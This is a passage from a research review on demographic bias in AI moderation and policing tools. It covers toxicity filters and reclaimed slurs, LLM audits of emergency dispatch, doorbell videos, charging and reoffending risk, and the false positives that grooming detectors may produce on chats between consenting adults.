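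Commercial filters still had the problem six years later. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to filters from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw during 2024. They found that the filters often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. In one test, Google's service received 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them toxic, and flagged 385, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. The texts were about a group, though, and their writers may not have belonged to it.

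In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through Perspective. A significant number of the accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The researchers point to "mock impoliteness", the friendly insults that LGBTQ people exchange partly to cope with hostility.

The comparison between drag queens and white nationalists does not give an error rate for Perspective. Researchers commonly define toxicity as rudeness or disrespect that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. Drag queens may well use more rude words than white nationalists, who can argue politely for expelling a minority. Perspective's scores become seriously misleading when read as a measure of hatred or danger.

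### Language models and reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur is one that members of the insulted group use among themselves without contempt, as many people now use "queer". Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, built a test from tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They replaced the slur in each tweet with a blank, which gave them 109 templates, and filled the blanks with eight slurs. Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged whether the resulting tweets were harmful. The annotators considered 15.5% harmful if the writer belonged to the group that the slur names, and 82.4% if not.

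When GPT-3.5 was not told who had written a post, it flagged 97% of the posts that the annotators thought harmful even from a member of the group. Only 18% of the posts it flagged were harmful by that standard. Since 15.5% of all the posts were, these figures imply that it also flagged roughly four in five of the harmless ones. Ordinary posts by queer users would probably fare better, because Dorn and colleagues deliberately picked tweets that another filter had scored as highly toxic.

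The models' scores also depended too heavily on which of the eight slurs a sentence contained. The choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores, but no more than 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgements.

Dorn and colleagues report that the models did worst on posts that clearly came from a member of the group, such as one that refers to the group as "us". GPT-3.5's precision on these posts fell to 5%. But the published figures imply that only about 15 of the 464 posts were harmful, and precision falls when harmful posts are rarer. The same figures imply that GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged about 60% of the harmless posts in this subset, a smaller share than in the full set, so the clues about the writer may have helped a little.

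Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight somewhat newer systems on 300 posts containing slurs against Black people, gay men or women. Four were general models, including GPT-4o, and four were built for moderation. Their agreement with annotators from the targeted communities ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the slur against Black people, nearly every system scored below zero. WildGuard, one of the moderation models, flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs. Its developers designed it to check requests to chatbots, so this result is better evidence of how it performs on social media than of how it performs at its intended job.

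People disagree about these posts too. The labels came from an earlier paper, *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, by Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), who recruited 21 annotators through groups for Black, queer and female AI researchers. Agreement within each community was poor, at 0.06 to 0.21, where 0 again means chance-level agreement. No classifier could agree closely with all the annotators, so some of the low kappa scores reflect real differences of opinion.

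Newer general models can be much more accurate. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested 13 models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. OpenAI's small gpt-5.4-mini flagged 9.7% of the harmless items and missed 19.4% of the harmful ones. Two of the other models flagged a sentence about how hard and freeing it was to come out to one's parents. One of these, a small Llama model, flagged 85% of all harmless items, so its mistake is poor evidence of bias against gay people in particular. Hu did not break the results down by group or dialect. For dialect, the best recent evidence is still Törnberg's study, in which nearly every model was more likely to label African American English toxic.

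### How far the remedies work

The simplest remedy is to tell annotators about dialect. Sap and colleagues had people label 1,351 tweets under different instructions. Annotators given no special instructions rated tweets in African American English as offensive to someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions named the dialect, and to 30.1% when annotators were asked to consider the writer's likely race. Three quarters of the annotators who gave their race were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment measured only the labels, so it does not show how much a classifier's false positive rate would fall. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that such prompts can reinforce annotators' biases instead of correcting them.

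Other researchers have corrected the labels by machine. According to the same survey, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3 to translate tweets from a Black-oriented dialect into a white-oriented one, then used the translations to help relabel the training data. A model trained on the new labels had a lower false positive rate on Black-oriented tweets. As with the dialect tests, the quality of the result depends on the quality of the translations.

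Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, changed how the classifier is trained while keeping the same labels. In their adversarial method, the classifier learns to detect abuse while a second program predicts the dialect from the classifier's internal numbers. Training rewards the classifier when those predictions are wrong, which discourages it from using dialect as evidence of abuse. They report substantially fewer false positives for African American English, with little loss in detecting hate speech.

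Balanced data would address the fault in collection. If developers added enough harmless posts containing "gay" or "his ass" that the words were no more common in abuse than elsewhere, the words would be useless as evidence. But finding enough such posts is difficult. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026), an entry in a competition to detect reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs in English, Spanish and Italian tweets, reports that the available data is scarce and that reclaimed uses are much rarer than other uses. People also reclaim slurs differently across languages and cultures, so examples from one may not help much with another.

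With a language model, the developer can put the missing context in the prompt. Dorn and colleagues added a sentence saying that a member of the group had written the post, which helped GPT-3.5 somewhat but did not help Llama 2. Adding four worked examples with explanations helped much more, raising GPT-3.5's precision from 18% to 31% and Llama 2's from 19% to 40%. By the same rough calculation as before, GPT-3.5 then wrongly flagged a little over a third of the harmless posts, down from four fifths, and Llama 2 wrongly flagged about a fifth, down from 70%. The third model, from Mistral, became more precise mainly because it flagged fewer posts, and its recall fell from 65% to 28%.

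However, platforms rarely know their users' sexuality or race and would have to ask or guess. Many users would reasonably object, especially if the police might see the answer.

Chance and Chang tried defining reclaimed and derogatory use in the prompt, a remedy that needs no personal data. Recognition of reclaimed slurs improved in four systems and got worse in two, while the other two could not take such instructions. In ShieldGemma, one of the systems that improved, an instruction that reclaimed language was not a violation lowered the scores of reclaimed posts by 0.13 on average. It also lowered the scores of derogatory posts by 0.06, so some of the gain came from leniency towards both kinds of post.

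### What this implies for crime detectors

The mistakes that led an abuse detector to flag "I saw his ass yesterday" can also occur in a crime detector. Its labellers may misunderstand a group's speech, or its developers may collect too few innocent texts from that group.

The size of the gap in abuse filters does not predict its size in classifiers that look for grooming or trafficking. Even for a single abuse filter, the false positive rate depends heavily on the texts. Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless items in one dataset and 42.3% in another. Swearing is reasonable evidence of abuse, but it may be weak evidence of grooming or trafficking. If so, mistaking dialect for swearing would matter less when looking for those crimes.

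One result suggests that these errors don't automatically turn into accusations of crime. Llama Guard 3, another of the moderation models that Chance and Chang tested, sorts harmful text into 14 categories, including violent crimes and sex-related crimes. It flagged many reclaimed slurs, overwhelmingly as hate, and chose the violent crimes category fewer than ten times for each slur. This was a small test of one model, and the posts contained nothing that resembled grooming.

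The labels may also differ in how subjective they are. Whether a slur is offensive depends on who uses it and who is listening, and members of the same community disagree. An investigation can sometimes establish whether an adult was trying to lure a child, so a detector trained on proven cases would depend less on annotators' judgment. It would still need innocent conversations for comparison, including explicit and flirtatious ones between adults.

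## Tests of language models on police decisions

Researchers have started giving language models tasks that police and prosecutors do, such as deciding how quickly to answer a call, whether to charge a suspect and how likely someone is to reoffend. The most direct experiments change only the demographic group of the person involved and keep the other facts of the case the same. They have found that the models' decisions differ between groups, mostly where the right decision is unclear, but the differences do not always disadvantage the minority group.

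### Emergency dispatch

*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, on transcripts of invented 911 calls. The models gave each call a priority, using a system from many American call centres that the researchers reduced to five levels. A call scores 1 if it needs no officer, 2 if it is routine, 3 if it reports a past crime or a possible danger that nobody witnessed, 4 if it reports violence in progress, and 5 if it is a rare emergency that needs specialists.

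Each of the 15 scenarios had two versions that differed in one detail. In five scenarios, one version mentioned a person's Islamic dress or Muslim name and the other did not. In another five, the caller either described the suspect as a Black man or mentioned no race. The last five changed someone's gender. An interpreter also translated every call into Mandarin, with Chinese street names and institutions. Each of the 11 models classified each version 30 times in each language, for a total of 19,800 classifications.

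For every combination of model, scenario and language, the researchers calculated a bias delta:

bias delta = average score with the cue − average score without it

For gender, the bias delta is the average score for the female version minus the average for the male version. Suppose a model scores the neutral call 3 every time, and scores the call with the cue 4 in 12 of the 30 runs and 3 in the rest. The averages are 3.0 and 3.4, so the bias delta is +0.4.

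Six scenarios described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage-taking. The models nearly always gave these a score of 4, whoever was involved, and the average absolute bias delta was only 0.015. In the other nine scenarios it was 0.207, equivalent to about one call in five moving by one level. The table gives the average across all eleven models for eight of those nine.

| Scenario | Cue | English | Mandarin |
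|---|---|---|---|
| Man leaves a backpack in a subway station | Islamic dress or name | +0.39 | +0.23 |
| Man with a backpack stands near a monument | Islamic dress or name | −0.23 | −0.26 |
| Someone follows the caller home | Female victim, not male | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Neighbour has bruises after a night of screaming | Female victim, not male | +0.09 | +0.20 |
| Burglar takes only underwear | Female victim, not male | about 0 | +0.17 |
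| Drunk man harasses people outside a bar | Black man | +0.12 | +0.06* |
| Man follows the caller home | Black man | −0.22 | −0.11* |
| Thief takes a bicycle overnight | Black man | −0.03* | +0.02* |

*The difference could be due to chance.

In the ninth, a woman asks shoppers for directions, and the Islamic cue again tended to lower the priority.

Across all 15 scenarios, religious cues had the largest average effect, at 0.193, compared with 0.117 for a change of gender and 0.082 for a mention of race. The gender gap was about twice as large in Mandarin as in English, while the race gap was about half as large. A police force that tested a model only in English would therefore underestimate how differently the model treats men and women who call in Mandarin.

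Seven of the eleven models gave an English-speaking caller lower priority when the man following them was Black. This is surprising because Törnberg found that nearly all models were slightly more likely to call a person with a Black name aggressive. Lower priority would also make a frightened caller wait longer for help. Guey and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected for open racism, but the data can't confirm this. The test also had no version in which the caller described a white man, so any physical description might have lowered the priority.

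Model rankings from this test are sensitive to individual scenarios. DeepSeek had the largest average gap, at 0.269, followed by Claude at 0.221, and Llama 4 Maverick had the smallest, at 0.033. More than half of Claude's average came from the monument scenario, where the Islamic cue lowered its score by 1.67 levels in English and 2 levels in Mandarin.

### Does ambiguity explain the gaps?

Guey and colleagues conclude that bias appears when a call's content doesn't settle its priority. Their prompt defined level 4 to cover crimes in progress, so a witnessed assault belongs there regardless of who commits it. A report of a man standing near a monument could reasonably get several scores, so a demographic cue could affect the decision. Human dispatchers also find unclear calls harder. The researchers cite a study of 515,155 police calls in which dispatchers accurately classified 93% of in-progress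 incidents but only 83% of the others.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate ambiguity. All six of the clear calls were violent, so the models may have ignored the cues because the calls were serious. The scale could also hide some bias, because a violent call already scores 4 and a slightly more suspicious model would have to jump to a level meant for fewer than one call in 10,000. The researchers also seem to have grouped the scenarios after seeing which ones had small gaps, which makes their significance test comparing the two groups less convincing. A stronger test would first measure how much dispatchers disagree about each neutral call, then check whether the gap grows with the disagreement.

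Ambiguity also does not explain the direction of the gaps. The same Islamic cue raised the urgency ratings for an abandoned bag and lowered them for a loitering man. The bicycle theft, which the researchers count among the unclear calls, produced almost no average gap.

If the explanation is right, the writer's demographic group would affect text flags most in borderline chats, where an investigator would most want a second opinion, and least in chats that clearly describe abuse.

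### Doorbell videos

*As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024) describes an earlier experiment with 928 short videos that owners of Amazon Ring doorbell cameras had shared online. The researchers gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, all now several generations old, up to ten frames from each video. One prompt asked whether a crime was happening and another asked whether someone should call the police. Human annotators had separately recorded what the person in each video was doing, and judged that 39% of the videos showed a theft or break-in.

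The models' answers about whether a crime was happening were often inconsistent with their answers about whether to call the police. Gemini never answered that a crime was happening, but it recommended calling the police for about 45% of the videos. For videos in which the annotators saw no crime, GPT-4 recommended calling the police in 12% of its answers, Gemini in 39% and Claude in 43%. The GPT-4 figure excludes refusals, which made up four fifths of its responses to the police question.

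The results by neighbourhood are harder to interpret. The prompts did not give the location, but the researchers knew it and matched it to census data. They estimated the effect of the area's racial makeup while holding constant the activity, the time of day, the person's gender and skin tone, and local income and housing. By this estimate, GPT-4 was 31 percentage points less likely to recommend the police in an all-white area than in one with no white residents. The difference was 16 points for Gemini and 9 points for Claude, though Claude's could be due to chance.

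In the simple rates, by contrast, no model recommended the police significantly more often in mostly minority areas when the video showed no crime. When the video did show a crime, Gemini recommended the police in 65% of cases in mostly white areas and 52% in mostly minority areas. The study is therefore weak evidence that innocent visitors to minority neighbourhoods face more false alarms, though it suggests that the models responded to something about the surroundings. In minority areas, Claude recommended the police about 45% of the time whether or not there was a crime, so its advice there was useless for identifying crimes.

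Darker skin did not make any of the models significantly more likely to recommend calling the police. Gemini was 6 points less likely to recommend it for darker-skinned people, partly because it gave more noncommittal answers about them. Jain and colleagues suspect that this is because computer-vision researchers have paid so much attention to skin tone. Törnberg explains the favourable treatment of Black names in hiring similarly, but both explanations remain conjectures.

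### Charging and reoffending risk

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo, 2026) tests charging decisions and is the closest match to the dispatch design that uses real police documents. The study used 20 police reports of shoplifting and drug offences from Buffalo, Seattle and Oklahoma City, with 30 copies of each. Half the copies of each report had a Black man as the suspect and half had a white man, with both the stated race and the name changed. GPT-3.5-Turbo then wrote more than 144,000 memos recommending whether to prosecute.

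The recommendations did not differ significantly by race. The model leaned towards prosecution for everyone, even when the prompt came from a defence lawyer or when the researchers had added unconstitutional police conduct to the report. This could still widen racial disparities, because if police arrest Black people more readily, a tool that recommends prosecuting nearly everyone will pass that disparity on to the courts.

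The lack of a racial gap is only mildly reassuring. The reports stated race openly, and one of the prompts asked the model to list the defendant's race. In Hofmann and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 responded favourably to this kind of cue but still showed prejudice against dialect. Pulvino and colleagues also warn that GPT-3.5 may have been too crude to pick up subtle signals in a report, and that newer models could be more sensitive to them.

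Smaller models sometimes openly treat race as evidence. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (Hall, Subbiah and colleagues, 2025) tested a Llama model with three billion parameters on records of real defendants from COMPAS, a risk-scoring system used by American courts. The model reasoned step by step about whether each defendant was at high or low risk of reoffending. In one attempt, it rated a 21-year-old Black man with no prior charges high risk, citing his age and race. In another attempt, it treated his race as neutral and rated him low risk.

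The researchers used this inconsistency to reduce the bias. They had the model reason about each defendant 32 times, and trained a second model to score each attempt r for fairness, from 0 to 1. The final answer is a vote in which each attempt has a weight proportional to

e^(r / 0.2)

The fair attempt in the example scored 0.931 and the biased one 0.699, so the fair one counts about 3.2 times as much. The details varied across tasks and settings, but on COMPAS the method cut the gap between Black and white defendants' false positive rates by 25% to 75% without reducing accuracy.

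The method still leaves a gap. When Hall and colleagues applied it to a Mistral model, the false positive rates became more equal, but the gap in recall was wider than with a simple majority vote. The fairness scores are also imperfect, because the second model sometimes penalises reasoning that mentions a stereotype only to reject it. Unlike the dispatch audit, this experiment compares different people instead of changing one person's race, so some of the original gap may reflect differences in their criminal records, which depend partly on whom the police watched and caught.

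### Summaries, statements and risk forms

A language model can influence a case without making any decision, by writing the documents that officers and prosecutors read. Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, reviewed 15 police tasks in England and Wales that such models could perform, and gave 42 examples of what could go wrong. Most are hypothetical. These are the ones most relevant to demographic bias:

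| Document | Possible problem | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript or summary | The tool omits or misrepresents local dialect, including terms for people's roles or illegal goods | Hypothetical in policing; translation research has found similar errors |
| Transcript or summary | The tool misrepresents children, neurodivergent people or people speaking a second language | Hypothetical |
| Summary | The emphasis changes with the subject's gender | Research on care records, not police records |
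| Witness statement | The tool picks "he" or "she" according to stereotypes about jobs | Hypothetical in policing; general tests of models show the bias |
| Statement or report | The tool repeats victim-blaming language from its training data or an officer's notes | Hypothetical |
| Domestic abuse risk form | The score or emphasis changes with the offender's race, sex or another protected characteristic | Hypothetical |

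The review describes failures, but none demonstrates demographic bias. In a trial by Hertfordshire police, a tool added a woman's height and hair colour to a witness statement, although nobody had described her in the interview. West Midlands Police used a false result from Microsoft Copilot in its intelligence before a decision to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans from a football match. False information like this would become a source of demographic bias if it followed stereotypes, for example if a tool were more likely to add a weapon when the suspect was Black.

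A faithful summary can also carry over bias from the original report. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites research in which descriptions of the same crime varied with the race and gender of the offender and victim. How common this is in police reports is unknown. The same paper warns that generative models tend to strengthen the sentiment of a text, so the summary of a slightly hostile report could be more hostile than the report itself. Calder and colleagues add that one tool's output may become another's input, and that an invented detail in a witness statement could end up in the case summary that a judge relies on at sentencing.

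### Missing tests

The largest gap in this research is the lack of a test that compares current models' errors across demographic groups on real police material. Researchers can get such material. In *Prose and Cons*, Abrams and Choi used 41,332 police stops that lawyers had already assessed to train models to evaluate the conduct of the police rather than the suspects. The best model identified illegal stops with over 90% accuracy.

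For *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) obtained 4,879 police reports through public records requests and tested how well a program could predict an arrested person's race before and after another program removed the obvious clues. Given one report about a white person and one about a non-white person from the same county, the program identified which was which 82% of the time when it had all the information. Its accuracy fell to 70% without names, skin colour and explicit mentions of race, which California requires prosecutors' offices to remove before the first charging decision. It fell to 63% when locations, hair colour and eye colour were also removed, where chance would give 50%. An experiment that changes only a name or the words "Black man" therefore leaves many other signals of race untested.

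Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested four systems on 27 public recordings from British officers' body cameras. The best system overall attributed 28% of utterances to the wrong speaker, and 14% of the events it reported had no support in the footage. Attributing a threat to the wrong person could turn a victim into a suspect. But the annotators did not record anyone's race, gender or age, so the study can't show whether these errors affect some groups more often than others.

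None of these policing experiments varies a person's sexual orientation or involvement in sex work. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) covers more personal traits, including religion, wealth and non-binary gender, but it has models act as judges in court. The code and transcripts from the dispatch audit are public, so researchers could add new pairs of calls with little work. They would need to word the calls carefully, because selling sex is illegal in many places, and describing a loitering woman as a sex worker could change the alleged offence as well as the group she belongs to. In a fairer pair, a woman would report a robbery, and only one version would mention that she is a sex worker.

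## Why grooming detectors may flag consenting adults

The policing experiments did not include sexual orientation or sex work, but both matter to a program that scans private chats for grooming. A sexual message can be legal between adults but a crime when an adult sends it to a child, and the text may not show how old anyone is.

The first grooming detectors looked for offenders in chats that had already ended, usually to support a prosecution. Vogt, Leser and Akbik (2021) wanted to stop the abuse before it happened, so in *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats* they defined the task of reading a chat from its first message and raising a warning as early and as accurately as possible. These two aims conflict because an earlier warning rests on less evidence. Chehbouni and colleagues, who warn against police use of such systems, built their detector on this work.

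### From messages to a warning

The detector reads a chat through a window of 50 messages. It scores the window with BERT and logistic regression, and marks it as positive if the score is above a threshold. When a new message arrives, the window moves forward by one message and the detector scores it again. The detector raises a warning once five of the last ten windows are positive.

The last rule prevents a single odd result from triggering a warning. But neighbouring windows share 49 of their 50 messages, so five positive windows are far from independent judgements. An explicit exchange between two adults stays in each new window until 50 newer messages have replaced it, so it could make many windows positive.

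The system never clears a chat while more messages may come, because a groomer could otherwise escape detection by starting harmlessly. People in long relationships therefore have more chances to be wrongly flagged. If a couple's messages made up 100 separate stretches, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a false warning, the probability of at least one warning would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But the chances aren't independent, because the same two people write every stretch, so the risk would fall mainly on couples whose usual way of talking resembles the grooming examples.

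To protect privacy, each phone trains the classifier on its own chats and sends a server only the resulting weight changes, a method called federated learning. Chehbouni and colleagues also tried three ways of adding random noise, a technique called differential privacy, so that the finished model would reveal very little about any one message or user.

### Where the examples come from

Nearly all public research on grooming detection takes its grooming examples from the Perverted Justice Foundation, an American group whose adult volunteers posed as children in chat rooms. The group published the chats and helped the authorities convict people who approached these decoys. It ended the operations in 2019.

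Researchers have built several datasets from the chats. PAN12, made for a 2012 competition, combines them with innocent chats from IRC, an old network of chat rooms, and Omegle, a site that paired strangers at random. It splits each chat wherever the conversation paused for more than 25 minutes, giving about 222,000 segments, 2.58% of them grooming. ChatCoder2 contains 497 complete Perverted Justice chats and no innocent ones. Vogt and colleagues combined ChatCoder2's grooming chats with PAN12's innocent segments to make PANC, the dataset that Chehbouni and colleagues used.

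| PANC | Grooming | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Perverted Justice | IRC and Omegle |
| Segments for training | 1,753 | 17,598 |
| Segments for testing | 1,426 | 11,733 |
| Complete chats | 497 | None |
| Average length of a segment | 64 messages | 36 messages |

No real child appears in the grooming chats. *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks* (2020) says children would very likely have answered differently, which could have changed what the offenders wrote. Chehbouni and colleagues add that the volunteers often tried to get offenders to be sexually explicit and to arrange a meeting. The chats also lack the forceful persuasion and sexual extortion found in real cases. A detector trained on them therefore learns from examples of grooming that are unusually similar to chats between two willing adults arranging to have sex.

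The innocent chats have gaps too, with few or no conversations between partners, close friends or relatives. Vogt and colleagues say that the only personal or intimate chats among them come from Omegle, where people met at random and had no lasting relationship. Affection that develops over weeks therefore appears almost entirely in the grooming chats, and a model could learn to treat it as a sign of grooming.

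Vogt and colleagues give two examples of excerpts from real grooming chats that their largest model flagged, though in their view the excerpts could just as well have come from a chat between lovers. They conclude that the model was using a feature that separates grooming chats from other chats in the dataset but not in reality.

Sexual talk between strangers is a less obvious shortcut, because PAN12's innocent chats include some cybersex between consenting adults. Vogt and colleagues kept this source partly for that reason, but they don't say how many such chats there are. If there are only a few, a model could treat all sexual talk as strong evidence of grooming and still score well on average.

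A model could also learn to recognise which website a chat came from instead of whether it contains grooming. PAN12 kept cues specific to each platform, and these may have inflated the scores of competition entries, according to *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks*. The same problem could arise in PANC, where all the grooming comes from one source and all the innocent chat from others. The chats are also old enough to contain no emojis, and it is hard to predict how a detector trained on them would treat modern flirting.

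### The cost of fewer false positives

Chehbouni and colleagues compared a central model, trained on all the chats in one place, with the federated one. They then raised each model's threshold until its false positive rate was 1%.

| Model | Threshold | False positive rate | Recall | Precision | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Original | 7% | 95% | 62% | 0.83 |
| Federated | Original | 3% | 85% | 79% | 0.79 |
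| Central | Raised | 1% | 83% | 88% | 0.69 |
| Federated | Raised | 1% | 78% | 89% | 0.73 |

Speed is a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means a warning after the first message. For a warning after l messages, the penalty is

penalty(l) = 2 / (1 + e^(−p(l − 1))) − 1

and speed is 1 minus the median penalty among the grooming chats that the detector caught. The number p determines how quickly the penalty grows. Vogt and colleagues chose p so that the penalty would reach one half at 90 messages.

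With a higher threshold, the federated model wrongly flagged roughly 200 fewer of the 11,733 innocent test segments, but it also missed about 100 more of the 1,426 grooming segments and gave its warnings later.

The federated model originally had a lower false positive rate, but it also missed more grooming, so the lower rate does not mean it was better at telling grooming from innocent chat. When both models were held to a 1% false positive rate, the central model caught more grooming but was slower. With noise added for privacy, the federated model's false positive rate was between 2% and 4%.

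Raising the threshold can't always fix the problem. Chehbouni and colleagues trained a third model only on the small, balanced sample that they also gave to every simulated phone as a starting point. This model flagged 24% of innocent segments, and still flagged 9% when they raised the threshold to 0.99, because it gave many innocent people's chats scores close to certainty.

The 1% figure could also be higher on new chats, because Chehbouni and colleagues picked the threshold using the same test set on which they reported the results. The innocent texts were short segments, so the figure doesn't measure how often the detector would flag a couple over months of conversation.

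A detector can also have a low false positive rate overall but a high one for a small group. Suppose that 235 of the innocent test segments, or 2%, were sexual chats between adults. If a detector flagged half of those and no other innocent segments, its overall false positive rate would be 1%. Chehbouni and colleagues present the 1% limit as a first step towards not incriminating innocent people, but such a limit does little to protect a group that makes up a small part of the test set.

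### The warning about particular groups

Chehbouni and colleagues expect their grooming detector to make more mistakes on sexual or intimate conversations. They say it might be biased against sex workers, LGBTQI+ people and people "prone to online dating". But they did not measure error rates by group, so this prediction is untested.

The researchers also worry about race. Developers may train detectors on evidence from convicted offenders, and some groups are overrepresented in prison because of failures in the justice system. The researchers, several of whom work in Canada, cite Canadian government pages on Black and Indigenous people. A model trained on evidence from these convictions could link these groups' ways of speaking with predatory behaviour, much as the abuse filters linked African American English with offensiveness.

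This would happen only if the dialect were more common among the grooming examples than among the innocent ones. Overrepresentation in prison as a whole doesn't establish that, because only people convicted of grooming are relevant. The choice of innocent chats matters just as much, since the dialect would be poor evidence of guilt if those chats included plenty of ordinary conversation in it. Chehbouni and colleagues suggest first training a future system on data from convicted predators, which would make it necessary to check how common the dialect is in both sets of examples.

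The argument that detectors may flag the other three groups rests on the similarity between their conversations and grooming. *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory* (Bihani, Ringenberg and Rayz, 2025) uses a list of twelve grooming strategies. Several are also ordinary parts of adult courtship, including compliments, requests for pictures, questions about sexual history and checking whether the other person is willing.

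A sex worker and a client may discuss sexual acts explicitly, exchange pictures, agree on a hotel and promise to keep the meeting secret. *On the Impact of Sentiment and Emotion Based Features* (Bogdanova, Rosso and Solorio, 2012) describes an early detector that counted words such as "meet", "car" and "hotel" as signs of an offender's approach. But a booking usually involves a price and little of the slow trust-building that marks grooming. A model could learn this difference if its innocent examples included bookings, but nothing in the descriptions of PAN12 suggests that its innocent examples do. Such chats would be hard to collect, since they are private and, in many places, evidence of an offence.

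**Online daters.** ChatCoder2 labels three stages of grooming, which are exchanging personal information, the grooming itself and approaching the victim. Two adults who meet on a dating app may go through a similar sequence when they ask each other's age and location, flirt and arrange a date. Even people who know the outcome find the first stage hard to tell from ordinary conversation. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) describes the same difficulty with teenagers, because when an offender poses as a peer and builds a relationship slowly, the early sexual messages may look like genuine messages between young people.

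Some indirect evidence suggests that detectors react to people simply getting to know each other. In *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization*, An, Ryu and colleagues (2025) reran one of Vogt and colleagues' detectors on grooming chats in which people had labelled each message. In nearly half of the chats, the message that set off the warning had nothing to do with grooming. In another 29%, it was part of an exchange of personal information. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the detector reads up to 50 messages at once and may have reacted to something suspicious in an earlier one.

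An LGBTQI+ person who hasn't come out may ask a partner to keep the relationship secret, delete messages or avoid calling when their parents are home. Groomers make similar requests. A young gay adult might also complain to an older partner about hostile parents, which can resemble a groomer criticising a child's family to isolate the child. Some LGBTQI+ couples use pet names that suggest an age difference, though straight couples do this too.

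Language models may add their own bias, since "are groomers" is among the stereotypes about queer people that WinoQueer tests for. User reports could add another. Chehbouni and colleagues propose adding user-reported chats to the training data. If users are quicker to report unwanted flirting from someone of the same sex, the detector could learn their prejudice.

The bias could also run the other way. If most decoys posed as girls talking to men, a detector might be less likely to flag chats between two men, which would spare some innocent gay couples but miss abuse of gay boys. That would be a serious failure, because *Toward Integrated Solutions* (An, Silva and colleagues, 2025), a review of grooming research, lists belonging to a sexual minority among the factors associated with a higher risk of becoming a victim.

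This type of detector flags a chat, so someone still has to work out which participant is the suspect. In PAN's *Sexual Predator Identification 2012* (2012), competitors had to identify the predators among all the users. Most entrants first looked for suspicious conversations and then tried to separate predator from victim. If the participants are two consenting adults, neither is a predator, so a program that always picks one will wrongly accuse that person.

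### Tests on adult sexual chat

Bogdanova and colleagues ran the most direct test, though it predates modern language models. They trained simple classifiers to distinguish offenders' lines in Perverted Justice chats from cybersex between consenting adults. Classifiers that relied on short sequences of words or letters were right only 48% to 58% of the time on average, and guessing would give about 50%. This is consistent with the worry that the two kinds of chat use vocabulary too similar to tell them apart.

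A classifier with more elaborate features reached 94%. These included the share of words expressing fear or anger, the use of commands, and how persistently the writer returned to sex. A program may therefore be able to distinguish adult sexual chat from grooming if it analyzes more than explicit words.

However, the study used only 34 cybersex logs, half of them involving the same author, and set aside just 20 files from each side for testing. Bogdanova and colleagues also took many of the features from earlier studies of Perverted Justice chats, so those features may suit that site better than grooming elsewhere. They reported only overall accuracy, which doesn't show how many of the mistakes were false accusations.

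An, Ryu and colleagues' own detector, SCoRL, is designed to avoid flagging chats too early. They first trained a language model to recognise individual messages that people had labelled as grooming or as an approach, then used reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn rewards. SCoRL gained up to one point for flagging a chat at a risky message, depending on how early it did so, and lost the same amount for flagging at a harmless one. It also gained a full point for never flagging an innocent chat and lost one for missing a grooming chat.

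The precision figures imply that SCoRL flagged about 56 of the 11,733 innocent test segments (0.5%), while the detector from Vogt and colleagues flagged about 250 (2%). SCoRL caught 68 of the 69 grooming chats, and the older detector caught all of them. Most of the improvement seems to come from labelling individual messages, since a version without reinforcement learning flagged only about 40 innocent segments and missed no grooming chats.

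This result is hard to apply to real couples because the innocent test chats were much shorter than the grooming chats. An, Ryu and colleagues treated each innocent segment as a complete chat. These segments averaged 36 messages, while the grooming chats averaged about 2,050. Vogt and colleagues had removed innocent segments longer than 150 messages, so a program that ignored the words and flagged every chat at its 151st message would never have flagged an innocent one. SCoRL took more messages to flag a chat than the older detector did, so part of its low false positive rate may come from flagging chats only after most innocent ones had ended.

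An, Ryu and colleagues chose one chat in which consenting adults have cybersex to illustrate SCoRL's strengths. The older detector flagged it and SCoRL did not. The researchers give no error rate for the other adult sexual chats in the test set, but someone could calculate one by labeling those segments and counting the mistakes.

### Do detectors depend on explicit words?

A detector that relies on sexual vocabulary would be especially likely to flag consenting adults. Bihani and colleagues provide indirect evidence for this. They trained Sentence-BERT to estimate how many of the twelve grooming strategies appeared in three consecutive messages. They did this separately for offenders' chats with real victims, with police officers posing as children, and with volunteer decoys.

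The estimates were worst for the most dangerous messages. In the chats with real victims, the mean squared error was 1.3 at the lowest level of risk and 9.1 at the highest, or typical errors of about one and three strategies, respectively. Bihani and colleagues found that many of the badly estimated messages were manipulative but contained nothing sexually explicit.

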